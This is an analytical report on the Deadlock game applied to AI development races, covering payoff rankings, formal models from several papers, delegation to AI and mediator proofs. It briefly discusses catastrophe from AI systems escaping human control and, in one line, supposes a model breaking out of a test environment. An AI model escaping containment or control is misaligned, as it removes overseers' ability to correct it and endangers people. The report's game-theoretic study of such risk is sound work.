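# Deadlock in AI competition when actors do not want mutual restraint

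## What Deadlock is and how it differs from the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Deadlock is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player does better by competing than by holding back, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual competition to mutual restraint. Political scientists use it to describe arms races and trade wars in which the parties reached no agreement because at least one of them did not want one.

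Firms and governments are building more and more capable AI systems, and many of the people involved say that the systems could be dangerous. The usual explanation for why nobody stops is that nobody can trust the others to stop. This assumes that every competitor would accept a halt if it could be sure that its rivals would keep to it. Deadlock describes a competitor that would refuse the halt even then. Such a competitor may expect little danger from AI, think that each year of delay means a year of lost medical progress and economic growth, or distrust whatever regulator would enforce the halt. A few people hold a stronger view, successionism, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

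### Two actions and four payoffs

Two AI developers can each restrain, which means holding back development, or race, which means pushing ahead. Game theorists use four letters for one player's payoffs in the four possible outcomes. A developer gets T (temptation) if it races while the other restrains, R (reward) if both restrain, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker's payoff) if it restrains while the other races. These names suit the prisoner's dilemma but fit Deadlock poorly, because in Deadlock the "punishment" is better than the "reward".

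A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome after weighing everything it cares about, so payoffs depend on the player as well as the physical situation. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, give the example of farmers who share an irrigation system. The farmers may see the same system as a commons that needs costly monitoring or, if they trust one another, as a joint task in which everyone expects everyone else to do the upkeep. Likewise, two AI firms with the same chips and customers can be in different games, because their payoffs depend partly on how dangerous they believe AI is.

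The political scientist Kenneth Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that only the ranking of the payoffs matters in a game played once, not the size of the gaps between them. The standard ranking for Deadlock is T > P > R > S, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 are the simplest way to write it. Stanford University's teaching page *Other Dilemmas* uses the same matrix. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

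| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 1 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant action. The matrix is symmetric, so racing is also B's dominant action, and both race. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which neither player can gain by changing its own action alone. Each gets 2, compared with the 1 each would get if some outside force made both restrain.

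### The four games side by side

Three other games turn up far more often in writing about arms races. The table leaves aside equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Ranking | Best reply to a rival that restrains | Best reply to a rival that races | Nash equilibria | All restrain, or all race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race | Prefers all restrain |
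| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race | Prefers all restrain |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races and the other restrains | Prefers all restrain |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race | Prefers all race |

The stories behind the three names make the rankings easier to remember, and Oye tells all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, that suspect goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Each suspect is better off talking whatever the other does, so both talk and get moderate sentences, although both would have got light ones if they had stayed silent.

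The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and if they all stay at their posts, they will all eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the stag escapes. No hunter gains by leaving a hunt that is going to succeed, but one who fears that another will leave does better to go after a rabbit first. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A collision is worse than losing face, so a driver who is certain that the other will not swerve does better to swerve.

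In the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken, both players prefer mutual restraint to an all-out contest (R > P), and their difficulty is reaching that outcome or staying there. Deadlock has no outcome that both players prefer to an all-out contest.

### Why racing against a restrained rival does not prove Deadlock

A developer that says it would carry on even if its competitors paused may still want a mutual pause, although people often take willingness to race alone as the mark of Deadlock. Racing is dominant in both Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, because T > R and P > S in both games. The games differ only in the order of the two middle payoffs, R and P. If these change places in the matrix above, so that mutual restraint gives each player 2 and mutual racing gives each player 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players still race.

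Deadlock is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, even when the payoffs are given. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares its game with the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the unsafe action is dominant in every round. But its round payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, an ordering the paper itself classes as Deadlock. A risk that builds up over the rounds can change that classification for the race as a whole.

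Two questions are a better guide to an actor's preferences than its behaviour is. The first is whether it would race if its rivals stopped. If so, T > R. The second is whether it would sign a treaty that every party was certain to keep, if the alternative was that everybody raced. If so, R > P. Stating the alternative is necessary because an actor that expects its rivals to hold back anyway may refuse to sign in the hope of getting T.

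An actor that would race alone, even if its rivals stopped, and would also refuse a treaty for mutual restraint is an unconditional racer with Deadlock preferences. An actor that would race alone but would sign the treaty is in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. In chicken it would give way to a rival that was sure to race, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would race too. A stag hunt player would stop if its rivals stopped, and would sign. It is odd but possible for an actor to refuse the treaty and yet not race alone. Such an actor ranks universal racing first, as a firm might if its product were worth little until the whole industry had moved.

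A reluctant racer is one who races today but would sign an agreement on mutual restraint. While the race is on, reluctant racers can't be told apart from unconditional ones. Downs and Rocke (1987) explain in a footnote in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to unilateral reduction. In this report's notation, this is P > S, which holds in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Deadlock.

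Repetition brings the difference out. In a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face again and again, a player can promise to restrain as long as the other does and threaten to race if the other races. The threat has force because mutual racing is worse for both than what they have. Against a Deadlock player the same threat amounts to an offer of something that it wants. Nor would it help, with the numbers in the matrix, for the two developers to take turns at racing alone. Each would average 1.5 a round and can have 2 by racing every time. (If T were large enough for T + S to exceed 2P, turn-taking would pay, so this last result depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.)

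An enforcer changes the outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock, but Deadlock players would not want one. *A Primer on Game Theory*, a W. W. Norton textbook supplement, uses the example of national defence. Each citizen does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, and the state solves the problem by imposing taxes. Citizens in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to vote for the tax, while two Deadlock players would vote against it. Their opposition doesn't prove that the rest of the world should side with them, because the matrix includes only the two players. If their race endangers other people, that harm affects the payoffs only to the extent that the players care about it.

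### Where the idea comes from

Deadlock began as an entry in Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer's "A Taxonomy of 2 × 2 Games" (1966), which Oye calls the definitive classification. A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players make 24 × 24 = 576 possible matrices. Many of these are the same game with the rows, the columns or the players exchanged. Removing the duplicates leaves 78 games, 12 of them symmetric. Rapoport and Guyer numbered the games and left others to name them.

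Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing brought such games to diplomatic history in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977). According to the summary in Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, they argued that states bargain differently in different crises because the crises have different strategic structures. Scholars had used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to support the comforting thesis that much international conflict comes from the lack of a world government and not from the aggressive intentions of states. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that these two games were usually inadequate models of the problem.

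Oye turned Wagner's warning into a rule of method. Medical students are taught that when they hear hoofbeats, they should think of a horse before a zebra. Oye likewise wrote, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock." By this rule, analysts should first check whether the parties lack any shared interest, and only then ask why they failed to act on one. The rule concerns the order in which to try explanations. It is not an estimate of how many conflicts are Deadlocks, and analysts who follow it still need to consider other explanations.

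Oye's argument about the word "cooperation" is more precise. He uses it to mean deliberate coordination of policy, which he says is needed only under two conditions. First, the actors must prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, since otherwise they have no common gain. Second, they must prefer racing alone to restraining alone, since otherwise each would restrain without being asked. Oye calls the situation where the second condition fails Harmony. His example is a pure economic liberal, whom he considers more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries, and who believes that open trade is best for a country whatever other countries do.

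Oye concludes that the term "cooperation" does not apply if the condition about common gain fails for even one actor. In one of his examples, the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control. In another, a believer in autarky, the doctrine that a country should supply itself, would rather everyone protected their markets than opened them. This person and a liberal cannot be said to have failed to cooperate on trade, because they had nothing to cooperate on. The autarkist's case is relevant to AI because the preference comes from a conviction about what is good, so no amount of trust between the parties would change it.

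### When only one side has Deadlock preferences

One actor with Deadlock payoffs is enough to remove the mutual gain from restraint, a case called asymmetric Deadlock. Suppose developer A has the Deadlock payoffs and developer B has stag hunt payoffs, with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A races whatever B does. B would restrain if its rival did, but against A it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, so it races too. From outside, the two look the same. But B would gain from a move to mutual restraint, which is its first choice, while mutual racing is its third. A would block the move because it would go from its second choice to its third.

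If B is a chicken player instead, it gives way, and A gets T, its favourite outcome. A reluctant B therefore has considerable influence over what the race looks like, but none over whether A joins it. Downs and Rocke allow for such mixtures, remarking that each participant in an arms race may be playing a different game.

The weak point of this approach is working out which game the actors are playing. Fearon complains that theorists of cooperation gave no guidance on how to assign preferences, so most of the work went into arguing about the right ranking and about what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given case. He also thinks two-by-two games are poor models of what leaders face, because a treaty can take many forms and the parties disagree about which they want. They hold out and bluff over the terms before any question of cheating arises.

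A developer that rejects a treaty banning the training of larger models might still accept a cap on their size, or inspections, in which case its refusal was a bargaining position. An actor is in Deadlock over restraint itself only if it would reject every feasible form of mutual restraint. Developers may also misstate what they would accept. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list "strategic misrepresentation" among the sources of uncertainty that complicate arms races. In AI, a firm that wants no treaty may say it would sign if the others did, while a firm that would sign may say it will race whatever the others do, in order to get better terms.

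### The same game when the choice is delegation

Actors competing over AI also choose how much authority to give the systems once they exist, and the same four payoffs apply. Restraint here means keeping a working human check, in which someone with the time and knowledge to refuse reviews what the system proposes. Racing means full delegation, in which AI systems make decisions without such a check. A manager who approves every proposal without reading it has delegated fully, even if the manager is formally responsible for the decisions.

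Suppose a freight company has one large competitor. The payoff to the company's head is T if AI systems run only her company, R if people run both companies, P if AI systems run both, and S if AI systems run only the competitor. In a prisoner's dilemma, she hands control to AI systems because a company that waits for human approval will lose contracts to one that does not. She regrets this and would gladly support a reliably enforced industry rule that kept people in control at every company.

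The head of a company in Deadlock wants AI systems to run the company whether or not competitors do the same, perhaps because she thinks the systems make better decisions than her managers. She would delegate to them even if competitors promised not to, and she would oppose an industry rule against delegating because she wants to delegate.

Her ranking may differ in detail from the standard one. The standard ordering, with T on top, describes someone who wants to delegate but would like the competitor to be slow. If she does not care what the competitor does, then T = P and R = S. If she is an accelerationist, someone who thinks AI should advance as fast as possible, she may be happiest when the competitor delegates too, which puts P above T. In all three cases full delegation is dominant and she prefers P to R, so her preferences count as Deadlock.

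## Formal models: when an AI race becomes Deadlock

So far, this report has only ranked T, R, P and S. An actor's ranking depends on its beliefs about how good winning would be, how bad losing or a catastrophe would be, and how likely a catastrophe is. Calculating the payoffs from these beliefs shows which beliefs produce Deadlock and how strong they have to be.

### Payoffs from four numbers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, contains a simple model of this kind. Two sides each choose whether to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If neither builds it, nothing happens, so R = 0. If one side builds it, there is a chance p that the builder loses control, and both sides then suffer a catastrophe worth D. Otherwise the builder wins, which is worth W, and the other side loses, which is worth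 L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first AI matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. The payoffs are:

- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Because winning is better than losing, T > P > S for every p below 1. A higher risk of catastrophe lowers all three (if D is bad enough) without changing their order. The type of game therefore depends only on where R falls among them. The game is a stag hunt if R is above T, a prisoner's dilemma if R is between T and P, and Deadlock if R is below P.

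The essay assumes that the winner takes from the loser exactly what it gains, so L = −W. Winning and losing then average to zero, and P equals pD, which is negative whenever there is any risk, so Deadlock cannot occur. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at low risk and a stag hunt at high risk, and it changes from one to the other at p = W/(W − D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essay uses these figures to dispute a claim by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, that mutual restraint could not hold unless the risk was well over 50%. In this model, the threshold is as high as 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

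A footnote relaxes the assumption about L. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer mutual building to a mutual pause when the risk is low enough. The footnote treats this as a minor variation, which it is for the essay's purpose, because L does not appear in the formula for when a pause becomes stable. But L matters a great deal to whether either side wants a pause.

Suppose W = 10, L = −2 and D = −90. Catastrophe is still nine times as bad as winning is good, but losing is now a mild setback, as it might be for a country that could expect to share in the medicines and growth from the winner's AI. The formulas become T = 10 − 100p, P = 4 − 94p and S = −2 − 88p. P falls to zero at a risk of about 4.3% and T at 10%, while S is negative at every level of risk.

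| Risk of catastrophe (p) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0 | 2.12 | −3.76 | Deadlock |
| 6% | 4 | 0 | −1.64 | −7.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −14.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt |

At 2%, the actor expects to gain from an all-out race and would turn down a halt. At 6%, it would still race against a rival that had stopped, but it expects a loss if both race, so it would sign a treaty it could rely on. At 20%, it would race only if it expected its rival to race, because it would then lose 14.8 by racing and 19.6 by holding back.

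The less an actor minds losing, the more risk it will accept before it prefers a halt. With L at −10, it prefers a halt if there is any risk. With L at 5, it prefers mutual racing up to a risk of 7.7%, and with L at 10, where it does not care who wins, up to 10%.

Confidence about winning has a similar effect. If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −10), as the essay assumes, but one side has a 70% chance of finishing first, that side's average prize is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. This is the same as before, so it again has Deadlock preferences at any risk below 4.3%. The other side's average is −4, and it prefers a halt at every level of risk. The result is asymmetric Deadlock, even though the two sides want the same things and agree about the danger. If each side believes it is the 70% favourite, both have Deadlock preferences, although at least one of them must be wrong.

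### Three routes to Deadlock

If R can be nonzero, mutual racing beats mutual restraint when p is below (M − R)/(M − D), where M = (W + L)/2 is the average of the payoffs from winning and losing. This condition can hold because an actor thinks the risk is low, assigns restraint a negative payoff, or doesn't count catastrophe as a loss. The table keeps W = 10 and L = −2.

| Beliefs | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
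|---|---|---|---|
| A halt costs nothing (R = 0), catastrophe is terrible (D = −90) | p below 4.3% | 4.3% to 10% | Above 10% |
| A halt is costly (R = −10), catastrophe is terrible (D = −90) | p below 14.9% | 14.9% to 20% | Above 20% |
| A halt costs nothing (R = 0), catastrophe is no loss (D = 0) | Every p below 100% | Never | Never |

An actor in the top row may agree with its opponents about what is at stake and only think the risk is lower. Its position is fragile, since raising its risk estimate from 2% to 6% is enough to make it a reluctant racer.

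An actor may see restraint itself as harmful because it fears delay or distrusts regulators. If it puts the harm of a halt at 10, the same size as the benefit of winning, it stays in Deadlock until the risk reaches about 14.9%. Each further unit of harm raises that limit by about 1.1 percentage points. One reader of the essay commented that fast progress could decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author replied that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, but that the heads of AI laboratories might.

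A costly halt can also reverse the order of the two lowest payoffs. At a risk of 5%, this actor's payoffs are T = 5, P = −0.7, S = −6.4 and R = −10. It expects a small loss if both sides race, a larger one if it stands aside, and the largest if everyone halts. When the risk is below about 9.1%, S is above R, so the actor would rather lose the race than have everyone stop. The game is still Deadlock, although the standard version ranks R above S.

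That difference separates ideological racing from rivalrous racing. A rivalrous actor cares about being first. With R = 0 and L = −2, it prefers a halt to losing even if the technology is perfectly safe. An ideological actor wants the technology to exist, whoever builds it. One way to tell which kind an actor is is to ask whether it would rather see its rival finish or nobody finish, although this test can miss some. Between 9.1% and 14.9%, the actor with the costly halt would rather nobody finished than its rival did, but it is still in Deadlock.

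**Catastrophe not counted as a loss.** A successionist may regard a future run by AI systems that escaped human control as no worse than the present. With D = 0, every payoff from racing shrinks toward zero as p rises, but none changes sign. T, P and S are 8, 3.2 and −1.6 at a risk of 20%, and 1, 0.4 and −0.2 at 90%. Because the ranking stays the same, this actor could accept the most pessimistic estimate of p and still refuse a halt. If it considered an AI takeover good, for example with D = 5, P would be 4 + p, and a higher risk would make mutual racing more attractive.

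Few actors need to go as far as D = 0 to be in Deadlock. The risk limit depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with the prize, and the reader also commented that winning might mean control over the resources of the whole reachable universe. If W were 90, as large as the loss from catastrophe, and L stayed at −2, Deadlock would hold up to a risk of almost 33%. Moderate beliefs can also combine to raise the limit. With W back at 10, an actor that puts the harm of a halt at only 2 and catastrophe at −45 is in Deadlock up to a risk of 12.2%, nearly three times the original limit.

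### Which other models allow Deadlock

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) rule out Deadlock in the main model of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will develop AGI whatever they choose. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

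In this model, the payoff from mutual restraint (R) is (A + B)/2, and the payoff from mutual acceleration (P) is (A + B)/2 − c. Since the model requires c to be positive, R is always greater than P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Acceleration benefits a country only by improving its chance of being first, because AGI arrives either way and the model assigns no value to having it sooner. Someone who thinks that each year of delay means more deaths would reject that last assumption.

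An appendix considers a negative c, which would make mutual acceleration best for both countries. It dismisses this case as implausible because dangerous development would then be a net benefit. Even if that is right, an actor that wrongly believes acceleration is beneficial on balance still has Deadlock preferences.

Deadlock does arise in Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the model, in which the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, if those returns are large enough. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and g the extra return that each country gets in the meantime if both accelerate. By the paper's payoff table, mutual acceleration is better than mutual restraint if (1 − q)g > qc. With q at 10% and c at 90, g has to be more than 10. Racing is then also dominant if the interim return from accelerating together is no higher than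 from accelerating alone and no lower than from holding back against an accelerating rival. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, in which restraint brings the higher interim returns and can therefore last.

The other RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. R is therefore above P from the start. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, which all make the rivalry worse, and finally existential risk, which could create conditions for cooperation. An accelerationist would dispute the premise that mutual cooperation gives the highest growth, since faster growth is one of the main things accelerationists expect from racing.

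Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a conclusion that sounds like Deadlock. Tan studies a race already under way, in which one side will deploy AGI first. In the winner-takes-all case, the leader pays a deployment cost I and gets a prize V if the AI is safe. A catastrophe costs leader and follower the same amount, C. With p again as the chance of catastrophe, the payoffs are:

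- Leading: (1 − p)V − pC − I
- Following: −pC

The expected loss from catastrophe, pC, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a side compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/(1 − p), however large C is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + pC)/(1 − p). Between these two thresholds is Tan's "suicide region", where each side chooses to deploy first even though it expects a net loss, because it expects a larger loss from following.

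Racers in the suicide region would still prefer that everyone halt. Tan compares leading with following and gives no payoff for a universal halt. Suppose a halt is worth 0 and each side has an even chance of leading if both race. Then even racing alone is worse than a halt everywhere in the suicide region, so the game there is a stag hunt. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize V exceeds (I + pC)/(1 − p), and Deadlock only when V exceeds (I + 2pC)/(1 − p). With a 10% risk, C = 90 and I = 1, the suicide region covers prizes from 1.1 to 11.1, the prisoner's dilemma covers prizes from 11.1 to 21.1, and Deadlock covers anything higher.

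The threshold for Deadlock is also the one at which Tan's social planner, who adds up only the two racers' payoffs, would deploy. This is because the odds are even, so each side's expected payoff from mutual racing is half of the total. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they don't change the payoffs. But Tan also expects a side in the suicide region to hold back if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time; a Deadlock player would see the same news as a chance to win.

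In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something close to the suicide region among firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value when the market exceeds a critical size, in effect a number of competing firms. In smaller markets, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

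If a universal halt is worth 0, firms above the critical size would prefer a halt to a race, because they expect a loss even if they win. Below that size, the game could be either a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, depending on how bad it is to lose the race. In the paper, however, firms choose how fast to race, not whether to halt. UChicago Harris reports that individual firms may prefer a slower and safer race, which makes them reluctant racers with respect to pace. Such a firm could still be in Deadlock over a halt if it preferred even the fast race to no race.

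| Model | What restraint means | Can mutual racing be better than mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | Not if L = −W and the odds are even. Otherwise yes, at low enough risk |
| Abraham and colleagues, single choice | Baseline pace, with AGI certain to arrive | No, because c > 0 |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated choice | Baseline pace in each round | Yes, if (1 − q)g > qc |
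| Root, starting game | Mutual cooperation | No, because cooperation gives the highest growth |
| Tan, with a halt worth 0 added | Neither side deploys | Yes, if V > (I + 2pC)/(1 − p) |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with a halt worth 0 added | Nobody races | Not above the critical market size. Possible below it |

A model that assumes R > P is not evidence that R > P for real actors. The RAND papers show how competition affects countries that would gain from mutual restraint, but whether real countries would gain is a separate empirical question.

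### More players and more than one risk

The model with W, L, D and p has only two players, and adding more makes an all-out race less attractive to each of them. With n equal racers and a payoff of −2 for each loser, the average prize is (10 − 2(n − 1))/n. This is 4 with two racers, 2 with three, 0.4 with five and zero with six. The risk limit for Deadlock falls too, from 4.3% to 2.2%, 0.4% and zero. An actor that races only because it thinks the risk is low should therefore favor a halt more strongly as more rivals enter.

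The number of racers matters much less to an actor that values a halt at −10. Its limit falls from 14.9% with two racers to 11.1% with six, and however many join, it never falls below 9.1%, the level at which the actor is indifferent between losing and a halt. An actor with D = 0 and R = 0 is indifferent to catastrophe but still minds losing, so it leaves Deadlock when there are six racers. Such an actor stays in Deadlock in a crowded field only if it cares little about who wins.

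These figures hold the risk constant, but economists' models differ on whether more competitors raise or lower it. Polborn (2025) finds that additional players reduce recklessness, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Polborn's 2025 model resembles asymmetric Deadlock because all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level is an equilibrium.

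A common reason for racing is that an actor trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, which a single figure for risk can't show. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium and shows that it grows with the cost of catastrophe, so the people most worried about disaster can have the strongest reason to get there first. These people are still not in Deadlock. With the original values, an actor that puts the risk at 2% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins has payoffs of T = 8, R = 0, P = −5.8 and S = −19.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a racing rival, it gains 13.8 by racing too, compared with 5.88 if it thought both AIs carried a 2% risk. Distrust more than doubles its incentive to race and also makes it willing to sign a treaty. It would have Deadlock preferences only if it put the rival's risk below 6.8%.

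Risk may also depend on how hurried the work is. An actor might think that a lone developer could take its time, at a risk of 2%, while two racing developers would cut corners and raise the risk to 6%. Its payoffs are then T = 8, R = 0, P = −1.64 and S = −3.76, which is also a prisoner's dilemma. A low estimate of the danger from an unhurried project is therefore poor evidence of Deadlock, because whether P exceeds R depends on the actor's estimate of the risk in an all-out race.

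Finally, the model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that when both sides build, both AIs are used and each has an independent chance p of causing one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in a mutual race falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)², and P becomes 94(1 − p)² − 90. T and S do not change, because they apply when only one side builds. Deadlock now holds only up to a risk of about 2.2%, half the original limit, and the prisoner's dilemma from there to about 6.4%. Between 6.4% and 10% the game is chicken, because a second AI adds so much danger that a side does better not to build if its rival will. Above 10%, each side does better to restrain itself whatever the other does, which Oye calls Harmony.

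## Formal argument: why news about rivals' preferences does not change the choice

A developer with Deadlock payoffs will race even if a trustworthy adviser, human or AI, tells it that all its rivals want a treaty and it fully believes the adviser. The news changes what the developer expects its rivals to do, but racing is its best action whatever they do.

### The proof

Take a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. With the values used above (W = 10, L = −2, D = −90 and a halt worth nothing), its payoffs are T = 8, P = 2.12, R = 0 and S = −3.76. Let q be the probability it assigns to its rival racing. Its expected payoffs are:

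- Racing: 8(1 − q) + 2.12q
- Restraining: 0(1 − q) − 3.76q

Racing is ahead by 8(1 − q) + 5.88q. This is a weighted average of 8 and 5.88, so the lead is at least 5.88 whatever the developer believes about its rival. For any payoffs, the lead is (1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S). If racing is dominant, T − R and P − S are both positive, so the lead is positive for every q.

News about a rival's preferences affects this calculation only by changing q. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that other people's utilities matter to an agent only as information that helps predict what they will do. If the developer learns that its rival is frightened of AI, and q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its expected payoff rises from 2.71 to 7.41 for racing and from −3.38 to −0.38 for restraining. Racing's advantage grows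 from 6.09 to 7.79, so the reassuring news slightly strengthens the case for racing.

If q is 0.5, the developer races and expects 5.06. Suppose it could first see a perfectly accurate report on what the rival will do. Half the time it would learn that the rival will restrain, and it would race and get 8. The other half it would learn that the rival will race, and it would race too and get 2.12. The average is still 5.06, so the report has no value for this choice. *Strategic Information Exchange*, a 2010 paper on players who can learn from one another, likewise treats a rival's private information as valueless to a player if knowing it would not change the player's best action.

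The same report is valuable to a developer that puts the risk at 20%. Its payoffs are R = 0, T = −10, P = −14.8 and S = −19.6, which make the game a stag hunt. Without the report, at q = 0.5, it would restrain, with an expected payoff of −9.8. With the report, it could match the rival's choice and raise its expected payoff to −7.4. The report is therefore worth up to 2.4 to the developer.

According to a lemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, an action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the other players would make it a best response. So if racing strictly dominates restraint, no belief about the rival makes restraint at least as good as racing. Otherwise, some belief does, and news could in principle produce it.

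### What the proof assumes

The calculation uses the same q for both actions, so it assumes that the rival's choice does not depend on the developer's. Without this assumption, the argument can fail in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 6%, mutual restraint is worth 0 and mutual racing −1.64, so a developer whose rival was certain to copy it would do better to restrain. In standard Deadlock, racing is better however closely the rival's action follows the developer's, because the worst outcome from racing, P, is better than the best outcome from restraining, R.

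The argument also covers an exception that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets aside in a footnote. Functional decision theory holds that an agent should choose as if its choice determined what every agent that reasons the same way will do. Two players who reason identically would then restrain in a prisoner's dilemma but race in Deadlock, where both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

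The proof also holds the payoffs fixed, but news about a rival sometimes includes news about the technology. If a rival halts because its newest model broke out of a test environment, a developer that hears about it may raise its own estimate of p. It would have the same reason to do so if the model belonged to a university outside the competition.

Finally, the proof compares only two actions. A developer that is certain to race still has to decide how fast to go, how much to spend on testing and what to keep secret, and a report that its nearest rival is two years behind could affect all of these decisions. Racing may also stop being dominant if there is a third option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which defection is no longer dominant because players can opt out of the interaction. An offer to cap model size, or to build models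 jointly, therefore has to be judged on its own payoffs.

### Private recommendations from a mediator

Besides reporting what rivals want, a mediator can give both sides coordinated advice, and in some games this gets the players more than they could get on their own. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) gives an example based on Aumann's. Its payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, which make it a game of chicken.

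The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both restrain, only A races, or only B races. It then tells each player only that player's own part. If A is told to race, it knows that B was told to restrain, and racing gives A 5 instead of 4. If A is told to restrain, B is equally likely to have received either instruction. A then expects 2.5 whether it obeys or disobeys, so it has no reason to disobey. The same holds for B. The two players' payoffs add up to 6.67 on average, compared with 6 in the best equilibrium without a mediator. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by disobeying its instruction if the others obey theirs.

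No such scheme can get a Deadlock player to restrain. Let x be the probability that the mediator recommends restraint to both sides, and y the probability that it recommends restraint to the developer and racing to its rival. The developer will obey a recommendation to restrain only if

x(R − T) + y(S − P) ≥ 0

At a risk of 2%, this inequality becomes −8x − 5.88y ≥ 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so x and y must both be zero, and the mediator can never recommend restraint, however it randomizes its messages.

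A looser rule for obedience does not change the choice either. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides before hearing the recommendation whether to follow it or to commit to a fixed action. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) shows that even then, the recommendation is a dominant action whenever there is one.

The proof uses only T > R and P > S, so it also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in how much the players would gain if a mediator could enforce its recommendations. Ashlagi and colleagues measure this by dividing the highest total payoff in the game by the highest total in any correlated equilibrium. They use a prisoner's dilemma to show that the ratio has no upper limit. If T = 1,001, R = 1,000, P = 1 and S = 0, for example, enforcement multiplies the players' total by 1,000. In a Deadlock with T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, the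 ratio is 1 because the players already get the highest possible total by racing.

### Treaties and repeated play

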